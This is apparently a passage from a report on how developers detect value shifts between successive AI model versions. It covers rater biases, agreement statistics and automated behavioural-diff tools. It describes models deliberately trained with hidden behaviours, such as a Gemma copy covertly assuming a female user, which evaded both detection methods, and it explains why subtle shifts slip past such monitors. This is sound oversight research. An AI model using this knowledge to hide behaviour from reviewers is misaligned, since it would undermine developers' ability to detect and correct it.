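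If a developer makes an AI model's harmful answers rarer, the effect could lead reviewers to start flagging milder ones, so the problem would seem to persist. The opposite case, in which a problem becomes more common across versions, is more worrying, but there is less evidence for it. In one experiment with 22 students, Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead of rarer, and students became less likely to call a given dot blue. Similarly, reviewers who see more and more flattery might stop counting mild cases and so understate the increase. The researchers didn't run this reversed version with faces or ethical proposals.

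The students in these experiments judged hundreds of items in one sitting, whereas reviewers see successive model versions weeks or months apart and read plenty of other text in between. The effect could fade over such gaps or grow with years of practice. The students also judged one item at a time against a standard in their heads, so the result is more relevant to rating forms than to side-by-side comparisons.

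Independent confirmation is limited. The seven experiments support one another, but they come from one research team and one student population. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page where researchers nominate studies for replication, lists the paper as still needing one and includes a researcher's call for collaborators. Other researchers extended the idea to masculinity and femininity in *Prevalence Induced Concept Change In Gender Perceptions*, which had 300 participants. That extension is useful, but it doesn't repeat the original design.

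Developers can reduce the risk without first settling the psychological questions. If reviewers graded the old version last year and grade the new one today, a shift in their standards can look like a change in the model or hide one. Developers should instead mix saved answers from the old version with new answers and have the same people grade both in one session, without knowing which is which. Comparing today's grades for the saved answers with last year's would also show how much the reviewers' standards had shifted.

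### People who defend the opposite of what they chose

Memory is a poor substitute for saved answers, even over a few minutes. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles and others rated current disputes, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight crime. The experimenters then asked them to read three of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. A hidden paper slip had reversed two of the three, so someone who had agreed that monitoring should be forbidden now appeared to agree that it should be permitted.

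People noticed fewer than half of the reversals, even counting those who said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Even when people had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals. People who said their moral opinions were strong in general did no better than others, though politically active people were better at catching reversals on current disputes.

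Psychologists call this choice blindness. It has a longer replication record than Levari's effect. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have replicated it in a variety of domains. The original experiment used photographs of faces, and people missed 87% of the swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*.

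The closest test to model review is Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one, as raters do for RLHF. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and they were asked to justify it. They failed to object to 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. One person chose an answer linking Lucifer, the "morning star", to the planet Venus, but after the swap praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, as specific and accurate.

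Wu's figure overstates how often a review panel would miss a change in values. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, where Bhatia and colleagues found that most paired answers express nearly the same values, so people had little to object to in many of the swaps. Some participants may also have noticed a swap and said nothing, since paid online workers have little reason to dispute what a form shows them. Nobody had told them to look for a change, as a model reviewer would be told to do.

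Both experiments show that people are bad at checking a text against their own earlier judgement of it. A reviewer who approved last spring's version and now thinks the new one "sounds about the same" is relying on that kind of check. Neither experiment shows that people can't tell two answers apart when both are in front of them.

Accepting a swap may change what people prefer afterwards. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who had accepted reversed political answers shifted their voting intentions. If the same happens in model review, a reviewer who writes a justification for a slightly changed answer could come to see it as normal and apply that standard in the next review. Written justifications would then be weak evidence that a reviewer's standards had not changed, and the developer would still need to show reviewers the old answers.

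## What low agreement between raters shows

Reviewers comparing answers from both versions may disagree about whether the model's values changed. Their disagreement could mean the change is too small for people to perceive, but that depends on how researchers measure agreement, what question they asked, and whether that question has one right answer.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, can be high by chance alone. Suppose two raters each read 100 pairs of answers, with one answer from each version in every pair, and each rater flags 10 pairs as showing a change in values. Both raters flag 2 of the same pairs, each flags 8 that the other passes, and neither flags the remaining 82, so they agree on 84 of the 100 pairs.

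Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater flagged as many pairs as they actually did but chose them at random. In the example, raters flagging at random would both flag a pair 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, so these raters agree only slightly more than they would by chance, even though they agree on 84% of pairs.

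Kappa is for two raters who sort items into categories. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses on a scale, such as a 4 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, for ordered scales, and for items that some raters skipped. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, and it is interpreted like kappa.

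### How kappa can mislead

The same reviewers can get very different kappas depending on how common changes are. Two reviewers who each catch 84% of real changes, wrongly flag 16% of unchanged pairs, and make their mistakes independently will agree on 73% of pairs however common changes are. If half the pairs contain a change, their kappa is 0.46. If only 5% do, it drops to 0.14, because both reviewers mark most pairs as unchanged and would agree on 69% by chance.

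Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, can be low even when raters agree on most items, if nearly all the items fall into one category. Statisticians call this a paradox of kappa. It matters for reviewing successive versions because most answers from neighbouring versions probably express the same values. A developer could therefore see a kappa of 0.14 and give up on reviewers who are quite good at their job.

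Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025), in *MEDAL*, found the paradox in real ratings. They had language models simulate users in 600 chatbot dialogues and asked professional linguists to rate how human the simulated users sounded, from 1 to 5. Even using the lower score when two linguists rated the same dialogue, 98% of the dialogues got a 4 or a 5, yet Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.26. The linguists nearly always thought the simulated users sounded human, and the little variation in their ratings was mostly between 4 and 5.

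Kappa can also rise when raters differ more in how readily they flag changes. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 pairs. If each flags half the pairs, kappa is 0.20. If one flags 30 pairs and the other flags those same 30 and 40 more, raw agreement is still 60% but kappa is 0.31. In the second case, the raters may perceive the changes equally well, but one has a lower threshold for reporting them. A developer should keep the full table of who flagged what, because this pattern is visible in the counts but not in raw agreement or kappa.

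### Agreement in recent studies

No published study appears to report how well raters agree when they compare the values of two successive versions. The closest figures come from studies in which people looked for values in single texts or judged the quality of a chatbot's replies.

Three studies of values in text used categories from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory lists basic human values such as security, achievement and tradition. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026), two annotators marked which of ten values a text expressed and whether it encouraged or discouraged each one. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), 12 annotators picked the main value in short Russian texts, with two annotators for each of 1,000 texts. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans rated from 0 to 6 how strongly posts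 from X expressed each of 19 values.

Other studies measured quality. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) asked five people to score how similar each model reply was in content and style to one by a professional scriptwriter, and whether the model's reply was reasonable. The linguists in Mendonça and colleagues' study also marked whether the chatbot in each dialogue showed any of eight faults, such as being unsafe or lacking empathy. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) had 52 people rate how logically a model's advice followed from the reasons it gave.

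| Study | What raters judged | Raters per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakshit and colleagues | Whether a text expresses each of ten values | 2 | κ = 0.75 |
| Rakshit and colleagues | Whether it encourages, discourages or merely discusses each value, or omits it | 2 | κ = 0.81 |
| *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* | The main value in a text, out of ten | 2 | κ = 0.58 (62% raw) |
| Subasic and colleagues | Similarity to a human reply, and reasonableness | 5 | κ = 0.33 on average |
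| Epstein and colleagues | How strongly a post expresses each of 19 values | About 6 | Rank correlation 0.20 |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Logical quality of advice | About 2 | Weighted κ = 0.10 |
| Mendonça and colleagues | Whether a chatbot shows each of eight faults | 1 or 2 | Raw agreement from over 74% (repetitive) to over 95% (unsafe, non-factual) |

The lowest kappa, 0.10, measures agreement about logic rather than values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh told their raters to judge only the logic and to ignore whether they agreed with the advice. The average rating was 4 out of 5, so the ratings probably bunched near the top of the scale, which lowers kappa, as it lowered alpha for the simulated users.

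The correlation of 0.20 does concern values, but it is a strict measure. Epstein and colleagues ranked the 19 values by each person's scores for a post and compared the rankings. If a post expresses a single value and two people name closely related ones, such as caring and dependability, their rankings correlate at about −0.05, as if they had seen nothing in common. The calculation also excluded posts that both people rated zero on every value, although those ratings agree perfectly. The researchers therefore treat 0.20 as a lower bound on agreement. By a simpler measure, a typical person's rating differed from the average of the other raters by 1.1 points.

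That distance varied a lot by value. It was 1.6 points for both humility and caring, but 0.4 for personal security. The low figure may be weak evidence of how clearly people perceive security, because if few posts express it, most people will rate it zero and agree by default.

Agreement also depends on the texts. Each Russian text had an expected answer, the main value that two language models had agreed on. At least one of the two annotators chose that value for 95% of the texts, and both did for 61%. They agreed on some other value about 1% of the time, so in most disagreements one annotator had chosen the expected value. Epstein's posts came from people's own feeds, where writers don't build a message around one value. Answers from two model versions are more like these posts than like the Russian texts.

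The figure of over 95% for unsafe content also needs care because it is raw agreement. If two raters each marked 2 dialogues in 100 as unsafe, but never the same one, they would still agree on 96% of them. Mendonça and colleagues report, however, that the linguists' two sets of labels also matched well on the dialogues with faults.

Earlier studies measured how often people agree about which answer is better overall. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the labelers who helped train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and the crowdworkers who compared answers for them. If people choose each of the two answers about half the time, these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.46 and 0.26. Bhatia and colleagues found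 that the paired answers in preference datasets like these seldom differ in values, so we can't tell from these figures whether people would agree about a change in values.

### From disagreement to perception

Low agreement between reviewers does not by itself show that they failed to perceive a change between versions. That conclusion assumes that people who perceive the same change will give the same answer, which is true only under certain conditions.

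Low agreement suggests that reviewers can't see a difference only if the question has a single right answer. Suppose a new version more readily advises unhappy users to leave their marriages, and all ten reviewers on a panel see this clearly. Asked which version is better, five choose the new one and five the old one. Of the 45 possible pairs of reviewers, 20 agree, so pairwise agreement is 44%. That is slightly lower than the 50% expected from coin tosses, although every reviewer detected the change. A developer who collected only the votes on this one item couldn't tell this panel from ten people who were guessing.

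The reviewers must also understand the question the same way. Epstein and colleagues give the example of a post with the message that not all disabilities are visible. Every rater thought it strongly expressed concern for all people, and none thought it expressed tradition. They split on humility, because some read the post as a reminder to be humble about judging others. Presumably they all understood the post, but they had different ideas of what counts as expressing humility.

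Carelessness can also lower agreement, but it doesn't explain all of the disagreement among Epstein's raters. The study excluded people who failed simple attention checks and trained the rest on four practice posts. It then tested them on four more and excluded anyone who got fewer than two right. Some careless raters will have passed such an easy test, but agreement was still low after all this screening.

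When a change is faint, low agreement reflects weak perception by individual reviewers, but a panel can do much better. If each reviewer flags 60% of real changes and 30% of unchanged pairs, and half the pairs contain a change, the kappa between two reviewers is only 0.09. If 20 such reviewers read each pair, their errors are independent, and the developer counts a change whenever nine or more flag it, the panel catches 94% of the changes and raises a false alarm on 11% of the unchanged pairs.

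Real raters show some of this benefit. In Epstein's data, one person's ratings correlated at 0.20 with another person's but at 0.26 with the average of everyone else who had rated the post. The correlation tended to rise with the number of people in the average.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh's second experiment produced the result most relevant to model review. They gave a model scenarios in which someone faced a conflict between values and asked for advice. In one condition, the model got no information about the person. In the other, its instructions named two values that mattered to the person and were relevant to the scenario. Each of 51 participants read ten answers, five from each condition, and rated how strongly each answer emphasised certain values, from 1 to 6. Ratings for the person's two values were 0.19 points higher when the instructions named them. Ratings for other relevant values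 and for irrelevant ones hardly changed (0.01 and 0.00).

On average, people reading one answer at a time detected a small shift in exactly the values the researchers had changed. The evidence is modest, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the instructions had no effect. The participants also had a list of values to rate, which an unaided reviewer doesn't have. But this is one of the few direct signs that a group can perceive a slight difference in values between two variants of a model.

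High agreement doesn't prove good perception either. Two reviewers who pass every pair agree completely, even if neither noticed a difference. A panel whose members all share a version's slant can also agree without noticing it, since few people in the writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues objected to a slant that matched their own view.

### Separating noise from real disagreement

Developers need to know why agreement is low, because the remedy depends on the cause. Replacing careless raters or rewriting the instructions won't resolve a conflict of values. Each cause produces a different pattern in the data.

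The simplest way to check whether low agreement comes from mistakes or from different views is to give the same reviewer the same item twice, some days apart. Suppose reviewers repeat their first answer 82% of the time, as expected if each has a settled view of every item but gives the opposite answer by mistake one time in ten. Two reviewers with identical views would then also agree on 82% of items, and two with opposite views on 18%. If reviewers actually agree with one another on only 60% of items, mistakes alone don't explain the disagreement, and they hold the same view on about two-thirds of items and opposite views on the rest.

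Reviewers who rate the same item twice may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Leaving a longer gap between the two ratings, with many other items in between, reduces the problem.

If raters disagree because the differences are faint, they should agree more when the differences are larger. Subasic and colleagues tested this by having raters judge a randomly chosen reply and a rewording of the scriptwriter's own reply alongside the replies from ordinary models. Agreement was highest on these two, where the right scores were obvious. All five raters agreed on only about a quarter of all items, so much of the disagreement came from replies that were neither clearly similar nor clearly different. The raters understood the task and could do it when the evidence was strong.

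Vague or overlapping categories can be hard to fix. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students label sentences from TED talks according to whether the speaker was expressing a feeling, judging a person, or assessing a thing. The students practised for a semester and still didn't reach high agreement. None was a native speaker of English, and they had no time for the rounds of discussion in which annotators usually settle their differences. But the categories also overlap, since calling an invention brilliant can also be a way of praising its inventor.

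This kind of disagreement tends to cluster between particular labels, so a developer can see which definitions to sharpen or merge. Sometimes changing the question works better. In pilot studies, Subasic's raters couldn't consistently say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so the researchers asked instead whether each reply was reasonable. Language models that judge answers against a developer's written specification also give conflicting results, as a later section discusses.

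Raters' personal characteristics should help predict real disagreements between them, but not random errors. Epstein and colleagues found signs of this. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how much a person held the value predicted how readily they saw it in a post. The researchers suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. Republicans were also more likely to see humility or independent thinking in a given post.

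They then tried to predict individual ratings. A GPT-4o model fine-tuned on the posts that raters agreed on most gave ratings that correlated at 0.29 with those of individuals. A second model that also used each person's answers to 25 calibration questions reached 0.33. Some of the disagreement must be stable, since a person's answers to one set of questions wouldn't otherwise help to predict their answers to another. But the gain is small, and part of it may come from the additional posts the second model learned from. Most of the variation between people remains unexplained, and nobody knows yet how much of it is noise.

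Asking raters why they disagreed is cheaper but less reliable. Mendonça and colleagues interviewed several of their linguists, who attributed the few disagreements to personal opinion. They may be right, but a rater who misread a dialogue could also sincerely defend the resulting rating as an opinion.

### Whose background to record

To find out whether disagreement follows group lines, a developer needs information about the raters. Two public datasets support this kind of analysis. DICES (Aroyo et al., 2023) includes 350 chatbot conversations that more than a hundred people each rated for safety, and it records the raters' gender, age and ethnicity. PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024) links the ratings of 1,500 people in 75 countries to their survey answers about themselves. Neither dataset compares successive versions of one model, but a developer could use the same design to do so.

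Demographic details may not be enough for a model to match its advice to a person's priorities. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured this match using a 57-question survey of each person's values. For their main model, the correlation was 0.13 with no information about the person, and it stayed at 0.13 when the model was given the person's age, gender, politics and ethnicity. Naming the two most relevant values raised it to 0.37.

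This result depends on how well the model uses the information, and a better model might infer more from someone's politics. Still, it suggests that a developer who wants to understand why reviewers disagree should ask them about their values directly. Reviewers could answer these questions once, before they read anything.

### What to ask a review panel

Averages can hide a change that one group likes and another dislikes. Suppose ten reviewers all give the old version 5 out of 7, then five of them give the new version 7 and the other five give it 3. The average is still 5, so a report that lists only averages would show no change. The spread of the ratings would show it, because every rating is now two points away from the average instead of equal to it.

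Real splits are less clean, so finding them takes more judgments. If 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size prefer the new version, the combined vote is tied. Detecting the gap between the groups with 80% power takes about 95 independent judgments from each, which is practical for most developers. This test works only if someone has identified the right groups beforehand. If nobody has, it is worth looking for a grouping when reviewers disagree widely on items where each of them answers consistently.

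It also helps to ask reviewers separately what changed and whether the change is an improvement. Reviewers with different values can agree on the first question but may disagree on the second, so comparing their answers to both narrows down the cause of low agreement.

| Agreement on what changed | Agreement on whether it is better | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Reviewers perceive the change and share a view of it |
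| High | Low | Reviewers perceive the change and their values conflict |
| Low | High | Reviewers are responding to something the description question missed, such as style |
| Low | Low | The change is faint, the instructions are vague, or reviewers are careless |

Only the last row is much evidence that reviewers can't perceive the change, and even there the developer should repeat some items and check the instructions before concluding that. In the second row, adding reviewers will make the split clearer but won't resolve it, so the developer has to decide which view the model should follow, or whether it should take a side at all.

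Reviewers never completely separate describing from judging. Poole and Jahanbakhsh told participants to set aside whether they agreed with the advice, and the ratings changed only where they should have. But Epstein's raters were also only describing posts, and their own values still affected what they saw for some of the 19 values. A panel that describes a change therefore needs members with different values as much as a panel that judges one. If reviewers on opposite sides of an issue independently describe the same shift, shared leanings can't explain their agreement.

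## Behavioural diffs: comparing what two versions say

The readers in Nakajima and Mizuno's exercise were better at confirming a pattern than at finding one. In a behavioural diff, software collects both versions' answers to the same prompts, searches them for patterns, and produces a short list of claims for people to check, such as "the new version recommends professional help more often".

A behavioural diff has to pick out differences between two versions' answers that recur over many prompts and are mostly in the same direction. It can't simply mark the lines that differ, as programmers' diff tools do for files, because a model seldom words an answer the same way twice. Most methods need only the versions' answers, so outsiders can run them on commercial models.

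### Asking a language model what differs

The most direct method has a language model read the pairs of answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, ran it as follows:

1. Both versions answer the same 1,000 prompts, which come from the WildChat conversations.
2. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair of answers and lists the differences, noting which version shows each one more strongly.
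3. Software sorts the differences into groups with similar meanings. It first swaps the versions' names for a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up in the same group.
4. The language model sums up each group in one sentence. The sentence names the version that most of the group's differences name, and the researchers drop the group if that share is below 65%.

Suppose 90 of the listed differences concern advice to see a lawyer, and in 72 of them (80%) the new version gives this advice more often. The group would then produce the claim "the new version more often advises users to see a lawyer". If this were true in only 50 of the 90, the group would be dropped.

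Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) built an earlier tool of this kind, *VibeCheck*. They define a "vibe" as any scale on which people can perceive a difference between two answers, for example from formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads small batches of answer pairs and proposes scales. Two cheaper models then judge which answer in each pair lies further along each scale. Each judge sees every pair twice, once in each order, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as a tie.

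VibeCheck drops a scale if the two judges agree too little (a kappa below 0.2) or if the scale hardly separates the two models. It then trains a simple statistical model to predict which model wrote each answer from the remaining scores. GPT-4o looks for new scales in the pairs that the statistical model got wrong, and the cycle repeats. In one comparison, three rounds raised the share of correct predictions from 69% to 80%.

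### A check against human readers

Dunlap and colleagues tested whether VibeCheck finds the same differences that people notice. They used a 2023 study in which 200 people read answers by humans and by GPT-3.5 to the same questions and described how the two differed. Their observations were grouped into ten differences, and VibeCheck recovered eight, including GPT-3.5's formality, longer answers and lack of emotion.

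Some of the matches are loose. For example, Dunlap and colleagues match VibeCheck's finding that GPT-3.5 is cautious about giving advice with the human finding that its answers contain less bias and harmful information. The test also compared people's answers with a chatbot's, not the answers of two versions of one chatbot.

VibeCheck missed two differences that the human readers had noticed. GPT-3.5 sometimes invents facts, and it sticks to the literal question, while people address what the asker may have meant. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o overlooked these differences because they are weaknesses of GPT models. If so, a developer that uses its own model to compare its own versions may miss the faults that those versions share.

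VibeCheck found differences related to values when it compared models from different companies. On prompts from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus commented on ethics more often than Meta's Llama 3 70B, which engaged more readily with sensitive topics. Most of the other top scales concerned style, such as humour and bold type.

Dunlap and colleagues also warn that repeated runs of the tool can produce different scales. Under their standard settings, GPT-4o looks for new scales in only 20 pairs per round, so a difference that shows in one pair in a hundred has an 18% chance of appearing in the first round.

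### Counting features with a reader model

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced most of this reading with counting. They passed both versions' answers through a third model, the reader, and recorded its internal activity. Researchers can break this activity down, by a method explained in a later section, into features that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. The reader was Llama 3.3 70B, with about 61,500 labelled features.

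The method records which features become active at any point in each answer, then ranks them by how much more often they are active in one version's answers than in the other's. If a feature labelled "asks a clarifying question" is active in 30% of the new version's answers and 10% of the old version's, it ranks high because of the 20-point gap. A language model then relabels the top 200 features more carefully and condenses them into at most ten claims.

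The reader model need not resemble either version, because it only detects features in their answers, though it can detect a very wide range of them. It also needs to process each answer only once, however many comparisons follow. A developer could therefore compare a candidate with both its predecessor and a fixed reference version using little more computation than one comparison takes. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, having a language model list the differences took two to eight times as many tokens as this method.

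They also used the method to follow five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Each generation mentioned trade-offs or criticisms in its explanations more often than the one before. The models began offering personalised follow-ups with GPT-4.1. When playing a character, newer models more often described objects as if they were people, and GPT-5 did so almost every time.

The growing attention to trade-offs comes closest to a change in values, because a version that always mentions a policy's drawbacks may move from supporting the policy to a neutral stance. The method can detect this change without anyone suspecting it in advance. It doesn't show which topics the trade-offs concerned, so someone would still have to read the answers.

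A reader can only detect concepts for which it has a labelled feature. Jiang and colleagues found no labels for about 4,000 of the reader's 65,536 features. They suggest that this may be because Goodfire, which published the features, had removed many of the harmful ones. A reviewer looking for a shift towards dangerous advice might need those harmful features most.

### Frequency and accuracy

Both methods produce claims that may be wrong, so Kempf and colleagues checked them on 500 new prompts. A language model acting as judge received a claim and a pair of answers, and picked the answer that fitted the claim better or decided that neither did. The judge didn't know which version the claim named, and the order of the answers was random. Two measures summarise the verdicts:

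frequency = pairs where the judge picked a side / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where the judge picked the version that the claim names / pairs where the judge picked a side

For example, the claim might be that the new version more often advises users to see a lawyer. If the judge picks a side in 40 of the 500 pairs, the frequency is 8%. If it picks the new version in 30 of those 40, the accuracy is 75%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

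Jiang and colleagues had compared methods with a single number, the gap between how often a behaviour appears in each version. In the lawyer example, the equivalent number is (30 − 10) / 500, or 4%. Kempf and colleagues show that it equals

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

and that very different claims can get the same score. A claim that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.1. So does a claim that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. The first could describe a rare and serious change, and the second is barely better than guessing.

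This partly explains why the two teams disagree about which method is better. Jiang and colleagues report larger gaps for the reader method than for a language model that lists differences. Kempf and colleagues improved the language-model method, separated the two measures and found the methods about equal on both.

Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate how abstract each claim was, and the claims from the language-model method consistently scored higher. Abstract claims suit a review of values because "gives unethical advice" is easier to judge than a statement about connecting words.

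### Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

One of the three experiments by Kempf and colleagues closely resembles reviewing a new version. They compared the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with a preview release from September 2025. With both methods, they found changes that Google hadn't documented. The preview used more tables, headings and mathematical notation, while the stable release wrote more continuous, conversational prose.

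The researchers confirmed the main findings by counting. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable release's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and the share with LaTeX formulas rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The table lists example claims from this experiment and from the other two, which the next two parts of this section cover.

| Comparison | Claim, shortened | Method | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
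| Gemini releases | The preview uses tables | Language model | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini releases | The preview uses clear headings and sections | Language model | 87.4% | 70.0% |
| Gemini releases | The preview uses more mathematical symbols | Reader | 18.8% | 78.7% |
| Risky advice | The retrained model gives unethical or harmful advice | Language model | 3.4% | 100% |
| Risky advice | The retrained model gives potentially harmful advice, often oversimplified | Reader | 17.2% | 96.5% |
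| Risky advice | The retrained model's answers are much shorter | Language model | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| Assumed gender | The retrained model's answers are much shorter | Language model | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| Assumed gender | The retrained model states made-up information with confidence | Language model | 26.5% | 72.0% |

Across all claims about the Gemini releases, accuracy averaged 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the reader. In the other two experiments, where researchers had deliberately changed a model, both methods averaged more than 87%. Ordinary successive releases are evidently harder to tell apart than a model and a retrained copy of it.

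All the examples that Kempf and colleagues give for Gemini concern presentation. Three language models rated how interesting each claim would be to a practitioner if it were true, and the claim about tables got 1 out of 5, the lowest possible score. Google may have left the model's values alone, or the values may have shifted slightly without either method detecting it. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because nobody knows the full list of differences between the two releases.

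### A model trained on risky financial advice

The other two experiments used models with a known change. Developers can learn much more from these, because they show what a method misses as well as what it reports.

In one comparison, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on risky financial advice. This kind of training tends to make a model behave badly on other subjects too. Both diffing methods detected the harmful advice. The judge picked a side in only 17 of the 500 pairs, and the language-model method's claim was right in all 17. With so few cases, the claim's true accuracy could be as low as about 84%.

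The reader method produced a claim about much the same behaviour, with a frequency five times as high, because the claim covered harmful advice as well as advice that was counter-intuitive or against common best practice. Frequency therefore depends on how broadly a claim is worded, and a manager who reads that a problem affects 3.4% of answers should check the wording before treating the figure as the size of the problem.

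The most obvious change was length. The retrained model's answers averaged 68 tokens, against 496 for the original. The claim about shorter answers has a combined score of 0.73 and the claim about harmful advice has 0.034, so a report sorted by that score would list brevity well above harm. A value change that appears only on certain subjects will usually score lower than a change in length or formatting, which appears in nearly every answer.

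### A model that assumed its user was a woman

For the last experiment, Kempf and colleagues used a copy of Google's Gemma 2 from an earlier study that three of them had co-written. It had been trained to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Neither method detected this, but both detected side effects of the training, such as shorter, less detailed answers and occasional repetition.

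The training had worked, in that the model's answer reflected the assumption that the user was female when someone asked what to wear to a wedding. But ordinary prompts hardly ever brought it out. Kempf and colleagues had a language model rate how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to elicit the assumption, and only 57 were good candidates. They then collected 200 answers to each of these from both models. Fewer than 7% assumed a female user, and the two models didn't differ significantly. At that rate, answering each of the 57 prompts once would produce at most about four such answers.

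A larger search of nearly 20,000 WildChat prompts yielded 513 strong candidates and again no significant difference. The prompts had not drawn out the behaviour, so the two methods had nothing to detect, and a better clustering method or judge would not have helped. A few dozen questions about clothes, health and dating might have exposed the behaviour, but only someone who suspected it would have thought to ask them.

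Accuracy and frequency don't measure this kind of failure, because they score only the claims that a method makes. A method that reported one true but trivial difference would have perfect accuracy. Planting changes is the only way to count misses directly, and here both methods found one of the two planted behaviours. A developer could test its own tool the same way, by training several copies of a model with known value shifts and counting how many the tool reports.

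### Why a small shift in values would probably slip through

The invented shift in which support for immigration rises from 10% to 15% of answers shows how these methods treat a subtle change. If every prompt is about immigration and each answer's stance varies independently, the new version's answer would be more favourable in 21% of pairs, the old version's in 16.5%, and the rest would be ties. Even with a perfect judge, the claim "the new version is more favourable to immigration" would have a frequency of 37.5% and an accuracy of 56%.

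That is below the 65% a group of differences needs to pass the fourth step of the language-model method, so the software would almost certainly discard it. Support would have to rise from 10% to about 25% for the group to pass. The shift would pass more easily if both versions tended to support immigration on the same questions, because fewer pairs would then differ by chance.

A fixed threshold is crude because it ignores group size. With 1,000 pairs there would be about 375 differences, and a 56/44 split among them would arise by chance only about one time in 50. A rule that accounted for group size could keep this split, although a tool that tests hundreds of groups would need a stricter standard to avoid false alarms.

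The shift would be even harder to see in ordinary conversations. If one prompt in a hundred were about immigration, 1,000 prompts would produce about four pairs with different stances, and the software might not form a group from so few. Developers can make the shift easier to detect by asking only value-laden questions, like the 550 that Bhatia and colleagues collected, and by putting the answers into one format first. They could also instruct the language model to ignore layout and length when it lists differences. None of the three teams appears to have tried this on successive versions.

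### A language model does the perceiving

When Kempf and colleagues ran the language-model method, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences, summarised them and judged whether the summaries were true. If that model tends to overlook a kind of slant, it could miss the slant at every stage, and the agreement between the list and the verdicts would look reassuring but mean little. Using another developer's model as the judge would help, though models with similar training data may share some blind spots.

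The judge was also inconsistent on the question that mattered most. Two travel articles each advised modest dress "especially for women", but it classed one as assuming a female reader and the other as neutral. A newer judge, Gemini 3 Flash, disagreed with it about which of the two Gemma models assumed a female user more often in English.

The judge's instructions also affect the results. Kempf and colleagues told the judge to apply four tie-breaking rules before deciding that neither answer fitted. This pushes it to choose one even when the answers barely differ, which raises the frequency and may lower the accuracy. The frequency of 87.4% for clear headings therefore doesn't mean that 87.4% of the preview's answers had clear headings. For tables, which are easy to recognise, the frequency of 11.4% was close to the counted figures.

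Kempf and colleagues conclude that neither method is reliable enough to serve as a safety audit on its own, and that people must still check any important claim by hand. A reviewer can do this by reading the pairs behind the claim. A later section covers whether people make better decisions with such reports.

### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

Much of the difficulty comes from chance variation between answers. A developer can avoid some of it by looking at the probabilities from which a model draws its words. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) takes existing text and records the probability that each of two models assigns to each word. Text that is much more probable under one model than the other shows where their behaviour differs.

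They applied this to about 80 million words from web pages, books, academic papers, code and Wikipedia. For each word, they combined a numerical description of its context with the two probabilities, then trained a small network to find 3,000 recurring patterns in these data. They kept the patterns on which the two models clearly differed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a label for each.

The tool can find differences that don't show up in an overall score. The chat version of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model predicted the text much worse on average than its base model, but it did better on 17 of the 26 patterns on which the two differed, including conversational phrases and the style of stories.

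Tjuatja and Neubig tested whether differences in how well two models predict existing text also appear in the models' own writing. They chose eight strings, such as a tab or "https", each of which one model had predicted better than the other, and had each model write 500 texts from scratch. Six of the eight strings appeared significantly more often in the writing of the model that had predicted them better.

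The patterns they report are mostly about formatting, grammar and spelling, including an advantage for larger models on archaic words. Kempf and colleagues found something similar when they looked for the words at which the two Gemini releases differed most and had each release continue from there. The continuations differed mainly in details such as whether formulas were enclosed in single or double dollar signs.

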